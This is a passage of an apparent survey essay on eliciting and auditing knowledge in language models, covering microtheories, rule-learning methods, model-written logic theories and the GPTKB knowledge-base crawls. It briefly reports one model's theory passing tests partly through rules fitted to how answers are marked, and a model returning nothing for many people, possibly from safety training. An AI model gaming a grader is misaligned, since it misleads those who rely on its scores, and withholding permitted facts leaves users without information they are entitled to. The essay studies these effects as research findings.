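A hundred questions would give about 60-relevance in science and 30-relevance in medicine. If the ceiling is 100%, the rest of each curve follows from those figures, because the odds *y*/(1 − *y*) then equal (*x*/*K*)ʰ. In science, the odds rise from 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 at 100 questions to 0.9/0.1 = 9 at 940. The odds grow sixfold with 9.4 times as many questions, so *h* = ln 6 / ln 9.4, or about 0.80, and *K* is about 60. The same calculation for medicine gives *h* of about 0.68 and *K* of about 350.

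| Relevance | Science questions needed | Medical questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 350 |
| 80% | 340 | 2,700 |
| 90% | 940 | 8,953 |
| 95% | 2,400 | 27,000 |

Going from 90% to 95% in medicine would take about three times as many questions, more than twice the 12,723 that Jin and colleagues collected for the American exam. Even the 90% estimate would use most of their 10,178 training questions. Both estimates would rise if the ceiling were lower. The published curves fit almost perfectly, but that is weak evidence about the ceiling, because the WorldTree curves that diverged beyond the data fit almost perfectly too.

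The estimates also describe the whole fact pool, before any statements are removed, so they are an upper limit for a microtheory drawn from it. At 26 statements per question, 8,953 medical questions would produce more than 230,000 statements, of which a person could read only a tiny part. In the smaller experiment, cutting the medical pool to 100 statements reduced its relevance from 93% to 30%.

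That 93% is much higher than the curve would predict. The pool came from 641 questions, for which the reconstructed medical curve gives only about 60%. This is because the curves use the original training and test questions, which cover the entire exam, while the smaller experiment covered only four topics. Someone who wants statements about kidney disease alone could therefore use far fewer than 8,953 questions.

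Listing facts takes one model response per training question, but most of the computation for a microtheory comes afterwards, in the engine's search for proofs. Weir and colleagues estimate that running the engine on 8,953 medical questions would take hundreds of thousands of calls to language models. This is consistent with the limit of 40 attempts per question to break a sentence down, which alone allows about 358,000 attempts. Because p-relevance doesn't require the engine's proofs, a researcher can build pools from a few hundred questions, fit the curve, and drop the project before the proof search if the curve rises too slowly. Weir and colleagues expect the curve to rise too slowly for datasets such as Natural Questions, where each question is about a different detail from Wikipedia.

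### One relevant statement is not enough for an answer

A 90-relevant pool may still support far fewer than 90% of the answers. Jin and colleagues give the example of a 57-year-old man with weakness in his right arm and leg. His forearm is wasting and has reduced reflexes, while his leg is stiff. The student must identify what is most likely associated with the cause, and the correct answer is a mutation in the SOD1 gene. This requires knowing that the man's pattern of weakness and abnormal reflexes points to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), and that SOD1 mutations cause some inherited cases of ALS. A pool with only the statement about SOD1 could count as relevant to this question, but it would not enable the student to recognize the disease.

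The gap grows with the number of statements an answer needs. Suppose an answer needs three statements, and a set has an independent 50% chance of holding each one. The set then has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of holding at least one of them, but a 12.5% chance (0.5³) of holding all three.

Human judges of explanations find a similar difference. Jansen and colleagues had three systems combine about eight facts into an explanation for each of 50 science questions. Depending on the system, judges rated 79% to 93% of the facts relevant but only 44% to 72% of the explanations complete, meaning that the facts led from the question to the answer without a significant gap.

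A central statement can still be useful by itself. A student who already knows the signs of ALS may need only the fact about SOD1, and a textbook may supply whatever else is missing. So p-relevance reasonably predicts how often a microtheory will contain something useful, but it doesn't indicate how often the engine can prove the answer.

### Principles and separate facts

The size of the sets does not easily explain the difference between the two subjects. A 100-statement microtheory had about 25 statements per medical topic and only 11 per science topic, yet it held a central statement for far fewer of the medical questions. The smallest full cover also needed more statements per question in medicine. This fits the view of the medical experts who advised Weir and colleagues. They said that medicine has some general principles, such as the body's tendency to keep its internal conditions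 stable, but that the exam more often tests specific facts, such as the symptoms of von Hippel-Lindau disease, a rare inherited disorder that causes tumors.

Two studies also suggest that answering medical questions depends more on knowledge than on reasoning. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) finds that medical problems need richer subject knowledge than mathematical ones. In four of five medical benchmarks, accuracy correlated more closely with the quality of a model's knowledge than with that of its reasoning. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to separate questions that need complex reasoning from those that mostly need recall. Across 11 biomedical benchmarks, it put only 32.8% of questions in the reasoning group.

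MedQA's own share is probably higher, because Jin and colleagues found that 98 of 100 sampled American questions describe a patient and need several steps. But a question can take several steps without relying on a widely reusable principle. Each step in the ALS question uses a fact about one disease, which is of little help with a patient who has kidney stones. In school mechanics, an equally long argument uses the same law for a truck as for a shopping cart. A short list can therefore cover many mechanics questions, while a list for the medical exam has to grow with the number of diseases examiners include.

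However, this comparison uses only two exams, and each covers only part of its subject. A physiology exam might condense much better than MedQA, because much of how the body works follows from pressure, diffusion and feedback. A science exam that asked students to identify minerals might condense as badly as MedQA.

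## Having the model write general rules and keeping those that work

A statement enters a microtheory because an entailment engine used it in proofs of correct answers. The alternative is to have a model reason with a rule, use a program to compare the model's answers with the correct ones, and keep the rule if the answers are right often enough.

### Scoring rules by the answers they accompany

*Large Language Models can Learn Rules* (Zhu, Xue and colleagues, 2023) took this idea from rule mining, the search for regularities in databases, and applied it to rules that a language model writes. The method is called Hypotheses-to-Theories.

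One of their tasks is to work out how two people are related from a chain of family relations. Suppose Carlos is the son of the mother of Annie's brother. The model should reason that a brother's mother is one's own mother and that a mother's son is one's brother, so Carlos is Annie's brother. A prompt with worked examples gets the model to state each rule as it uses it. A program extracts the rules, checks the final answer, and updates two counts for each rule. Coverage is the number of times the rule occurs. Confidence is the share of those times in which the final answer was right:

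confidence = right answers / occurrences.

If the rule "mother's son is brother" occurs in ten solutions and eight of them end in the right answer, its coverage is 10 and its confidence is 0.8.

The researchers tried minimum coverages from 1 to 3 and minimum confidences from 0.1 to 0.9, and used the settings that worked best. For GPT-4 on family relations, these were a coverage of 2 and a confidence of 0.7. For addition in unfamiliar number systems, the coverage was again 2, but the confidence was only 0.5 in base 16 and 0.3 in bases 11 and 9. Such low thresholds make sense because other mistakes in a solution also lower the confidence of the true rules it uses. If a solution needs two other rules and the model gets each of them right 70% of the time, even a perfect rule will have a confidence of only about 0.49.

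In the second stage, the rules that were kept go into the prompt, and the model has to look up each rule there instead of recalling it. GPT-4 had trouble finding the right rule in a long list, so the researchers grouped similar rules under tags. The model writes the tags first, which narrows its choice to a few rules.

The experiments covered three tasks. The kinship questions came from the CLUTRR dataset. The model learned its rules from chains of two or three relations and was tested on chains of up to ten. For arithmetic, it learned from sums of two-digit numbers and was tested on sums of up to four digits. The third task, List Functions, has 250 puzzles. In each, the model must find the hidden rule that turns one list of numbers into another. In the table, every model reasons step by step from worked examples, and the List Functions scores are the share of test lists it transformed correctly.

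| Task | GPT-4, without → with rules | GPT-3.5, without → with its own rules | GPT-3.5 with GPT-4's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | 50.6% → 64.3% | 21.2% → 37.6% | 48.4% |
| Arithmetic in bases 16, 11 and 9 | 57.4% → 78.4% | 20.8% → 24.1% | 23.7% |
| List Functions | 57.4% → 76.1% | 28.1% → 46.6% | 58.0% |

GPT-4's gains are well outside the sampling error. On the 200 kinship questions, for example, a difference has to reach about 10 points to be outside it. GPT-3.5's gain in arithmetic is within the sampling error, and giving it GPT-4's better rules didn't help. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-3.5's strong tendency to keep using decimal rules even when the correct ones are in the prompt.

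GPT-4 followed the rules it was given, even when they were wrong. When the researchers replaced each rule's conclusion with a random one, GPT-4's score fell to 9.9% on kinship and 23.7% on arithmetic, far below its scores with no rules. The content of the rules therefore mattered, not just the reminder to use them.

### What a successful library contains

GPT-4's library for base 16 has 413 rules, 98.5% of them correct. They are entries in an addition table, such as 5 + A = F. Base 16 has 256 sums of two digits, and another 256 with a carried 1. A teacher would replace the whole table with one instruction, to carry at sixteen instead of ten, but the library doesn't include it. Zhu and colleagues use "rule" to mean a step that can be reused in other questions, which is a much weaker requirement than stating a principle. The filter shortens the list only by dropping rules that are rare or unsuccessful.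 The researchers note that the library has to fit into the prompt, so the method suits tasks that need no more than about 500 rules.

Some wrong rules were kept too. The base-16 library contains both the correct rule 3 + D = 10 and the wrong rule 3 + D = 16, which gives the total in decimal. Presumably GPT-4 sometimes wrote the decimal total as its rule but still carried correctly, so the wrong rule was credited with a right answer. The base-11 library, which used a lower threshold, is only 90.5% correct.

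The kinship rules have a different weakness. The library includes the rules that a wife's son is a son and that a son's aunt is a sister. In real families, the wife's son may be a stepson, and the aunt may be the wife's sister. A rule only has to match the dataset's answers often enough to pass the threshold, so it may fit the people in the test questions better than it fits real families.

### Condensing many lessons into a few principles

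Hypotheses-to-Theories and the microtheory method keep or drop the model's rules without rewriting them. In *Evolution without Large Models* (2025), the model also rewrites its rules in more general form. This method is meant to produce training data cheaply. A large model writes a few principles, and a smaller model follows them to write 20,000 examples for training a third model.

The large model, GPT-3.5, receives ten random batches of ten examples each. The first prompt instructs it to analyze what could be improved in a batch and to give insights that are "not focused on this one data point, but rather on the general principle". Its answers are the low-level principles. A program then groups them by meaning, with the same embedding model that Weir and colleagues used to find paraphrases. The second prompt presents one group at a time and calls for a single high-level principle, "capturing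 the essence of the feedback while eliminating redundancies".

The microtheory method lacks this second step. With it, a model could replace the statements about puppies' fur color and children's eye color with a single statement about inherited traits, even if no list contained that statement.

The researchers trained two small models, Gemma-2B and Qwen-1.8B, on data from two writers and averaged their scores on six benchmarks. The principles raised the average by a modest 0.9 to 2.7 points compared with data that the same writer produced without them. For Qwen-1.8B, the gain mostly made up for points lost in training. Its average was 40.2 before this training, 38.6 after training on one writer's ordinary data, and 40.1 after training on that writer's data with principles. When the researchers skipped the grouping and used the low-level principles directly, Gemma-2B's score fell from 36.6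 to 31.1 on a programming test and from 41.7 to 40.7 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This suggests the condensed version was more useful than the longer list.

The principles are bland. One set of nine includes advice to give clear and specific instructions, supply relevant inputs and avoid unsupported assumptions. They concern how to write a good training example and contain no subject knowledge, which probably explains why the researchers found smaller gains on most knowledge tests. The rewriting also failed to remove all the repeats. In the set for the other writer, three of the nine principles are about giving clear and specific instructions or context, and two are about continuous improvement. Asking a model for something "high level" can easily lead it to write sentences that are too vague to be wrong.

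The researchers didn't select principles by their effect on performance, either. They did remove each one in turn and retrain the model, and the score fell every time on both MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult questions by domain experts, but they ran this test to evaluate the finished set. Selecting principles this way would take a lot of resources, since testing each one requires a new dataset and a new round of training.

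### Writing a whole theory in logic

Rules written in English need a model to apply them, and the model may misread or ignore them. Answer-set programming, a form of logic programming, removes that uncertainty. A person or a model writes if-then rules, and a program called a solver works out exactly what follows from them.

Researchers have tried this on questions about images. For the question "Is the frisbee yellow?", the solver receives the objects in the picture as logical facts and the question as a series of steps, which are to find the frisbee and then check its color. The theory has to define each kind of step. One rule might make the check yield "yes" if the object has the color, and another might make it yield "no" if the solver cannot derive "yes".

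In *Declarative Knowledge Distillation from Large Language Models for Visual Question Answering Datasets*, Eiter, Hadl and colleagues (2024) deleted rules from a complete theory and had GPT-4 replace them. They kept a new rule only if the solver could parse it, it produced the expected answer, and it did not make the answer to any earlier example wrong. When they deleted every rule for the step that finds objects, accuracy on questions about real photographs fell to 9.5%, and GPT-4's replacements restored it to 99.9%. But when they deleted a random half of all the rules, accuracy fell to 7.2%, and GPT-4's replacements raised it only to 47.5%.

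By July 2026, models could write a theory from scratch. In the experiment by Higuera Ruiz and colleagues with the empty file and the one-hour limit, each model had 100 solved examples to test its theory on. It could edit the file, run the solver on an example, compare the result with the expected answer and try again, all without human help. The researchers then scored the theory on 200 hidden questions. They ran nine models three times each on three benchmarks: CLEVR (computer-generated scenes of simple shapes), GQA (real photographs) and CLEVRER (short videos of colliding objects).

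| Theory written by | CLEVR | GQA | CLEVRER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 97.5% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 41.8% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 85.0% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.2% | 85.0% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.7% | 0% | 0.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0% | 0% | 0% |
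| People | 100% | 77.5% | – |

The lowest scores don't measure what those models know. Every session with gpt-oss-120b ended after one or two commands, before the model had written any rules, and gpt-oss-20b often sent commands in a format that the software rejected. GPT-5 failed differently on GQA, where its theories ran but derived no answer to most of the questions.

The number of rules was a poor guide to quality. For GQA, Opus wrote 343 rules on average and Sonnet wrote 175, but Sonnet scored slightly higher. GPT-5 wrote 65, close to the 57 in the handwritten theory. The task did not reward short theories, so these programs are not condensed the way a microtheory is.

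### What exact checking gains and costs

With a solver, a rule's consequences no longer depend on a classifier's judgment. The same rules and facts always give the same answers, and anyone can trace an answer back to the rules behind it. Contradictions also become visible, and a theory that derives both "yes" and "no" for a question gets no credit for it. GPT-4's library, by contrast, contained two different values for 3 + D.

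But the solver checks only whether the rules produce the expected answers, and a rule can do that without being true. One of Opus's theories for the videos, which scored 97%, treats an earlier event as a cause of a later one if both involve the same object. To find what would still happen if an object were removed, the theory leaves out every event downstream of that object. Opus labelled this rule an approximation in a comment. The theory works for most of the test questions, but it is false as a general account of causes, because an object may take part in two unrelated collisions.

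One of Sonnet's theories for GQA answered all 200 test questions correctly, partly by using rules fitted to how answers are marked. If the answer is "horse", the theory also returns "horses", which is safe because an open-ended question is marked correct if the expected word is among the answers. The same theory infers that a picture was taken indoors if it contains a window, which would misclassify many photographs of streets. Rules like these may account for part of its lead over the handwritten theory.

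The main drawback of formal logic is that it supports a narrower range of inferences than ordinary language. He and Chen (2025) illustrate this in *From Reasoning to Learning*, a survey of rule learning, with the sentence "Sam is a dragon". An English reader may infer that Sam is dangerous, and a Chinese reader that Sam brings good fortune. A logic program infers neither unless someone has written the rule. If its only rule about dragons is that they fly, it infers only that Sam flies. This limitation doesn't show up in the image benchmarks because their annotations supply the facts, but for school science someone would have to decide in advance which properties of trucks, pencils and balloons to record.

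Researchers can limit the errors a narrow rule causes by recording which inputs it works on. In *VisualCoding* (2026), a model writes Python programs to answer questions about images and revises them when they fail. The system then uses training examples to fit a scope rule for each program it keeps, and accepts the program's answer only for inputs within that scope.

### Why success is weaker evidence of belief

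Weir and colleagues wanted generalizations that GPT-4 had already formed, so they used the correct answers only after it had listed its facts. In the logic experiments, the model receives the expected answers and edits its rules until they produce those answers. A finished rule from these experiments may therefore express either knowledge the model already had or something it inferred from the examples.

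Eiter and colleagues take the first view, writing that they "only elicit knowledge that is already present in the LLM" and use the examples as a guide. That is plausible for a rule that a laptop is a device, but much less so for a rule about the order in which CLEVR's question format lists the two sides of a comparison, which a model would most likely have to learn from the examples.

The results of Higuera Ruiz and colleagues also suggest that feedback shaped the rules. When Opus wrote its CLEVR theory in a single attempt, with ten examples and no solver, it scored 71.5%. Almost all its errors were wrong answers rather than programs that failed to run, so the later improvement to 100% required changes to the content of the rules. However, Opus also had more examples to consult when it worked with the solver, so feedback may not account for all of the improvement. Comparing the final theory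 with one the model wrote before seeing any solved examples would give a better idea of what it knew at the start.

Hypotheses-to-Theories falls between these cases. On the kinship questions, GPT-4 stated its rules before any program checked its answer, and the filter only chose among them. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the method works because the model already produces the right rule some of the time, so a kinship rule that survives the filter is fair evidence that GPT-4 had learned it. In the list puzzles, however, GPT-4 could only find the hidden rule from the examples, since nothing else indicates which rule a puzzle uses. One rule it found is to repeat each number as many times as its tens digit, so that 31 appears three times.

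Selection by success also removes much of what a model gets wrong. If GPT-4 often treats base-11 sums as decimal ones, a good filter removes the rules that would show this. Selection by entailment has a similar bias, though a false statement can survive it by fitting into a proof of a correct answer. Selection by success is stricter, which helps someone who wants reliable rules, but the rules it discards are as informative about what the model believes as the ones it keeps.

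## Extracting knowledge without questions: the GPTKB crawls

*Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a person's name, whereas WorldTree, the microtheories and the rule libraries all started from a collection of questions or puzzles. The Dresden researchers prompted GPT-4o-mini for everything it knew about that person, then about each person, place and organization in the answer, and so on. They called the result GPTKB, where KB stands for knowledge base.

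The crawl's seed was Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who imagined linked documents in 1945. The model returned its facts as triples of subject, predicate and object, such as (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT). Given a second prompt, the model sorted the objects into named entities, such as people and organizations, and everything else, such as dates and long phrases. Each new named entity then became a subject. The crawl reached Alan Turing in two steps and Kyoto in three. Afterwards, a program merged different names the model had used for the same relation, such as "instanceOf" and "isA".

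The prompt suggests 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones, because the lists varied too little in length without this guidance. The model seems to have followed these numbers rather literally. About 860,000 entities have 10 triples, 66,000 have 50, and most others are close to one of those values. So the amount of text about an entity partly reflects the wording of the prompt.

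### What fixed questions miss

Hu and colleagues object that fixed questions can only uncover knowledge that somebody thought to ask about. They call this availability bias, psychology's term for judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. GPTKB has 84,000 triples about art styles and 24,000 about hobbies. A test built from Wikidata, a large public database edited by volunteers, could not have found them because Wikidata does not include these relations. The objection also applies to microtheories, where a topic is only a distribution over exam questions.

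A stored knowledge base also lets people count its entries. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT how many individual people it knew and got no useful number. A later crawl, GPTKB v1.5, contains 1.2 million people. ChatGPT also predicted that it would know more men than women, while the crawl has 1.16 women for every man. However, only about 22% of the entries for people mention gender, so the ratio may be different among all the people the model knows about.

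### Whether a crawl ends

The large crawls all stopped before they ran out of new entities. Giordano and Razniewski (*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, 2025) tested whether a crawl could run out if it was limited to a small topic. They told the model to return nothing for subjects outside the topic, which was ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* or the DAX 40, an index of German shares. They ran GPT-4.1-mini ten times on each topic with identical settings, and all 30 runs ended on their own, typically after two or three hours.

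The researchers also varied the language and the model for the Babylon crawls. The crawls finished in seven of ten languages, but the Italian, German and French ones were still running after 96 hours, when the researchers stopped them. These three kept producing longer names for things they had already found, such as "the government of Elam during the Babylonian period" after "the government of Elam".

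Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and Teuken 7B, three of the six models, also failed to finish. Llama 4 Scout had reached 440,000 entities, including Iraq's central bank, founded in 1947. Teuken kept adding the syllable "mu" to a king's name, and each longer version counted as a new entity. The size of a crawl is therefore a poor measure of how much a model knows.

*GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, November 2026) presents a web tool that lets anyone run such a crawl on any topic, in any language, with any model that has a compatible interface. Users can watch the queue of entities grow or shrink and set limits on time and cost. The researchers used it to crawl Babylon again. With Llama 3.3 70B, the German and Italian crawls now ended, even without the tool's new step for merging different names of the same thing. But the crawl with gpt-oss-120b, which had ended in about an hour in 2025,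 was still running at the six-hour limit and producing about four times as many triples per entity as before. Whether a crawl ends seems to depend on the combination of model, language and settings.

### Whether a second run gives the same result

Repeated runs of GPT-4.1-mini were similar in size but differed a lot in content. Giordano and Razniewski measured exact overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of entities that appear in both runs divided by the number that appear in either. For Babylon, this was 0.33. They also counted matches by meaning, treating two entities as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.95. On average, 58.3% of the entities in a Babylon run had such a match in another run.

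It is tempting to read this as a rise from 33% to 58% once differences in wording no longer matter, but the two figures are on different scales. The first is a share of both runs combined, and the second is a share of each run. If two runs are the same size and have Jaccard similarity *J*, the share of each run that appears in the other is

2*J* / (1 + *J*).

For *J* = 0.33 this is about 50%. The fourth column of the table applies the formula to all three topics.

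| Topic | Entities per run | Jaccard similarity | Exact matches, share of each run | Matches by meaning, share of each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Babylon | 1,670 | 0.33 | 50% | 58.3% |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 163 | 0.41 | 58% | 61.3% |
| DAX 40 | 274 | 0.51 | 68% | 69.0% |

Counting matches by meaning as well as exact matches raises the overlap between runs by only about 8 points for Babylon and 1 for the DAX 40. Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the extracted knowledge is "consistent but variably expressed", but on these figures wording explains only a small part of the difference between runs. In one pair of Babylon runs, 1,060 entities from the first had no exact match in the second, and only 152 of those had a match by meaning. The strict threshold for matching by meaning probably misses some paraphrases, so the true overlap may be somewhat higher.

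Much of the variation comes from how a crawl spreads from one entity to the next. When the researchers checked 20 entities that one run had and another lacked, the most common reason was that the second run had never reached the entity that led to the missing one. It missed the god Yahweh and the king Tushratta this way. The list of triples for a single entity also varied between runs. Hammurabi had 14 to 40 triples, and the Celestial Bull had seven in two of the ten runs and none in the other eight.

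Changing the seed or raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, made almost no further difference. Popularity mattered more, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.22 for entities missing from Wikidata and 0.51 for the most popular quarter.

A single run of any extraction method therefore deserves some suspicion. Yahweh's absence from a crawl of Babylon is hardly evidence that the model has no knowledge of him. Weir and colleagues collected their facts from one response per question, so a second pass would probably change their pools too. I expect less change than in a crawl, because a poor response to one exam question does not stop GPT-4 from answering the others, while a crawl that misses an entity also misses everything reachable only through it. Principles also come up in many questions, which gives the model several chances to state them. Building the same microtheory twice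 and comparing the results would test this.

Combining runs makes the results more stable. When Giordano and Razniewski kept only the entities that appeared in each of three runs, they got sets of 564 to 689 entities, and matches by meaning between these sets rose to 75%. However, this discards more than half of a typical run. Agreement between runs also shows only that the model states something consistently, and the researchers did not check whether the triples were true.

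### Accuracy and contradictions

The three large crawls all started from Vannevar Bush, but they used different models and the later ones took much longer.

| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
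| Time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| True, according to an AI judge | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
| False, according to an AI judge | 7% | 19.5% | 0.5% |

The judges compared a sample of triples with web search results. For the first crawl, they rated another 61% "plausible", meaning that the results neither confirmed nor clearly conflicted with the triple, so 31% is a low estimate of the crawl's accuracy. For the second, *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also reports a manual check of 100 triples, which found 75% correct, close to the judge's figure.

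Ghosh and colleagues contrast this with GPT-4.1's 90.2% on the knowledge test MMLU. MMLU is quite a different task, since it includes the right answer among the options. Even so, about a quarter of the facts that this high-scoring model lists freely are wrong or at least unconfirmed. Obscure subjects don't seem to explain this, because accuracy stayed about level as the crawl moved away from its seed and fewer of the entities appeared in Wikidata. In a sample of 50 triples that the researchers could not verify, 32 had a wrong object, often something related to the right one. One listed William McKinley, the nineteenth-century politician, as the current representative of an Ohio district.

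The audit also found that many triples lack the reverse triple they imply. Spouse and sibling relations hold in both directions, but GPTKB v1.5 has both directions for only 16% of its spouse triples and 23% of its sibling triples. A missing triple is not a contradiction, and the crawl might have failed to elicit something the model knew. To check, Ghosh and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing spouses. It named the right person 9% of the time, gave no answer 13% of the time, and made up an answer for the rest. The first GPTKB has clearer conflicts. For example, it lists the river Elbe under five names, with a length of 1,094 kilometers in three entries and 1,091 in two.

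Duplicates like these arise because the first two crawls mostly identified entities by name alone. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) gave each entity in GPTKB 2.0 a number and a short description. When "Munich" is listed as a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric, a model compares it with the entities already stored and identifies it as the film, not the city. The crawl lists 30 members of the eurozone, more than the actual 21, but it would have listed 365 without this step. Readers can trace these decisions in the interface described in *GPTKB 2.0* (2026).

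The real improvement in accuracy is smaller than the table's figures of 75.5% and 92.8% imply. The judge for GPTKB 2.0 saw a description of the subject along with each triple. This helps to identify the subject but may also bias the judge, since a model wrote the description. Three judges working without the descriptions rated between 76% and 84% of the triples true. However, people who checked 200 triples found 94.5% true, though a second annotator who checked half of them rated 90% true.

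### What the models leave out

A model's accuracy can be high because it outputs only high-confidence statements. To measure omissions as well, *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) introduces BeQu, a benchmark of 10,000 entities drawn at random from Wikipedia. For each entity, a model extracted about 110 reference triples from the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. Precision is the share of the tested model's triples that these texts support, and recall is the share of reference triples that follow from the tested model's triples.

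In September and October 2026 they ran 20 models on 500 of the entities, using the prompt from the first GPTKB. The overall score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a high score requires both to be high.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 34.9% | 0.452 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% | 26.4% | 0.402 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 25.0% | 0.390 |
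| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8% | 8.9% | 0.162 |

No model had a recall above 35%, partly because the prompt suggests 5 or 10 facts for less popular subjects, and a list that short can hardly cover 110 reference triples. The low recall therefore doesn't mean that the models know only a third of what is on the web about these entities. But the suggested length doesn't explain all of it. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 for more facts, its recall rose from about 21% to 27% and then levelled off.

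Recall also depends on how often the model answers at all. Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of the 500 entities at low reasoning effort, but for only 15 at high effort. Its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, though its weights presumably held the same knowledge. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, and Giordano and Razniewski suspect safety training is the cause.

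The models also described things that don't exist. The researchers invented 100 entities, including a Dresden subway and a National Archive of Future Events. GPT-5.4 listed facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. In a crawl, one such entity can lead to others.

BeQu still has some availability bias. It has no fixed questions, but Wikipedia's editors decided which entities it could include, and a true fact in a model's output lowers the model's precision score if the collected pages omit it.

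### A knowledge base for every model

In *Epistemic Twins* (2026), Razniewski and colleagues propose that researchers build "epistemic twins", which are large, readable approximations of what models know. They argue that benchmarks and attempts to trace outputs to particular weights are limited because researchers must know what to look for. According to *GPTKB Studio*, developers should eventually publish such a twin with each model, as they now do with model cards, the short documents that describe a model's uses and limits.

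This would be valuable for audits. A journalist could look up the statements extracted from a new model about a politician, and a researcher could compare two versions of a model across millions of entities. A crawl costs a few thousand dollars, which is little compared with the cost of training a leading model, but it takes 70 days, so a developer would have to start well before release.

"Twin" overstates how closely such a knowledge base matches the model. A second crawl would differ from the first, and the BeQu results show how much of its knowledge a model may omit. Giordano and colleagues themselves call such a knowledge base a lower bound on what the model holds. Even that description is too strong for the false triples, because some may be guesses that the model would not repeat.

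### Things and principles

The prompt for all these crawls contains the line "If the subject is not a named entity, return an empty list." Hu and colleagues restricted the crawl to named entities because their early attempts strayed into translations and facts about words.

The restriction to named entities excludes most of what a microtheory is meant to cover. Gravity, friction and inherited traits are not named entities, so a crawl doesn't normally explore them. "Newton's second law" has a name and might be included, but its content would be a phrase at the end of a triple, which the crawl wouldn't explore further. In a sample of 1,000 entities from GPTKB v1.5, Ghosh and colleagues placed 60% under the humanities, 23.8% under the arts, 0.2% under science and none under mathematics.

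Models do not strictly follow the line. In BeQu, GPT-5.4 listed facts about scientific concepts when given the same prompt, and it scored higher on them than on any other kind of entity except events. In a crawl, the sorting step would probably remove many such concepts before they became subjects. Researchers could drop that step for a small topic such as mechanics and see whether the crawl still ends.

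The form of the output would still be a problem. A triple suits a fact about one thing, such as who designed a statue. An English sentence much more easily expresses a conditional claim about any two objects, such as that the heavier one needs more force for the same deceleration. A crawl also has no equivalent of the selection stage. It merges different names for the same thing but doesn't rank facts by how much they help to explain, so even the small Babylon crawls have nearly 12,000 triples each. A person can search or query that many triples, but can't read through them as they could a short microtheory.

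Using a crawl to supply the incidental facts that Weir and colleagues take from Wikipedia, alongside a microtheory's principles, looks more promising for medicine than for school science. It would not work well for school science because a fact such as the density of pencils concerns something that, like gravity, is not a named entity. The medical exam often depends on separate facts about particular diseases and genes. For example, the link between SOD1 and ALS fits into a triple, and a crawl that started from ALS might well find it without anyone having written a question about it.

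## Does a model use the principles it states?

Weir and colleagues describe microtheories as an "interpretable window into a model's topical knowledge", and there is a reasonable case for this. GPT-4 presented the statements as facts, it repeatedly stated the same principles, and the correct answers to most of the training questions follow from them. If a student had written those statements, a teacher would conclude that the student understood a good deal of science.

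A teacher would assume that a student who can state Newton's second law will usually apply it too. This is less clear for a language model.

### What the proofs leave open

An entailment tree shows that some statements are enough to support an answer, but GPT-4 may have reached the answer in another way. When it answers that a truck needs more force to stop than a car, it may be applying Newton's second law or recalling a similar sentence about trucks from its training text. The answer and the tree would be the same in both cases.

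One reply is that it doesn't matter how the model reaches its answers. Under interpretationism, a view in philosophy, a system has a belief if people can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has the belief and acts rationally. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) leaves open whether this account of belief is right but uses prediction as its test. On this view, nobody has to find the second law written in GPT-4's weights, but the statements do have to predict what GPT-4 will answer. The microtheory experiments only tested how well the statements support the correct answers.

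The proofs also come from a separate engine that combined statements from different lists, so GPT-4 may never have connected a sentence it wrote about shopping carts with a question about trucks. The engine's classifier was trained on GPT-4's judgments of thousands of steps, so it should accept roughly the steps GPT-4 would accept. But it only approximates those judgments, whereas in REFLEX the model itself judged each step.

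A more serious problem is that selecting statements through proofs of correct answers tends to leave out misconceptions, such as a belief that heavy objects always fall faster than light ones. Researchers could largely fix this by collecting proofs of the answers GPT-4 chose, whether right or wrong. If it scored 96.3% on the 854 science training questions, as it did on ARC's Challenge set, this would change the answer to be proved for only about 30 of them, but those are the questions most likely to reveal a misconception.

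The prompt's examples shaped the statements too. Weir and colleagues write that they "cue the LM to generate WorldTree-like facts", and found that the most used science statements were very similar to WorldTree's. The examples supplied the form of the statements but can't have supplied all the content, since GPT-4 also wrote about lung disease and kidney disorders, which are well outside school science. A model that had only memorized many separate cases might still write a general sentence if every example in its prompt was one. Repeating the extraction with examples in a different style would show how much of the list depends on them, although repeated GPTKB crawls differed a lot even with identical prompts.

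### Defining a concept and applying it

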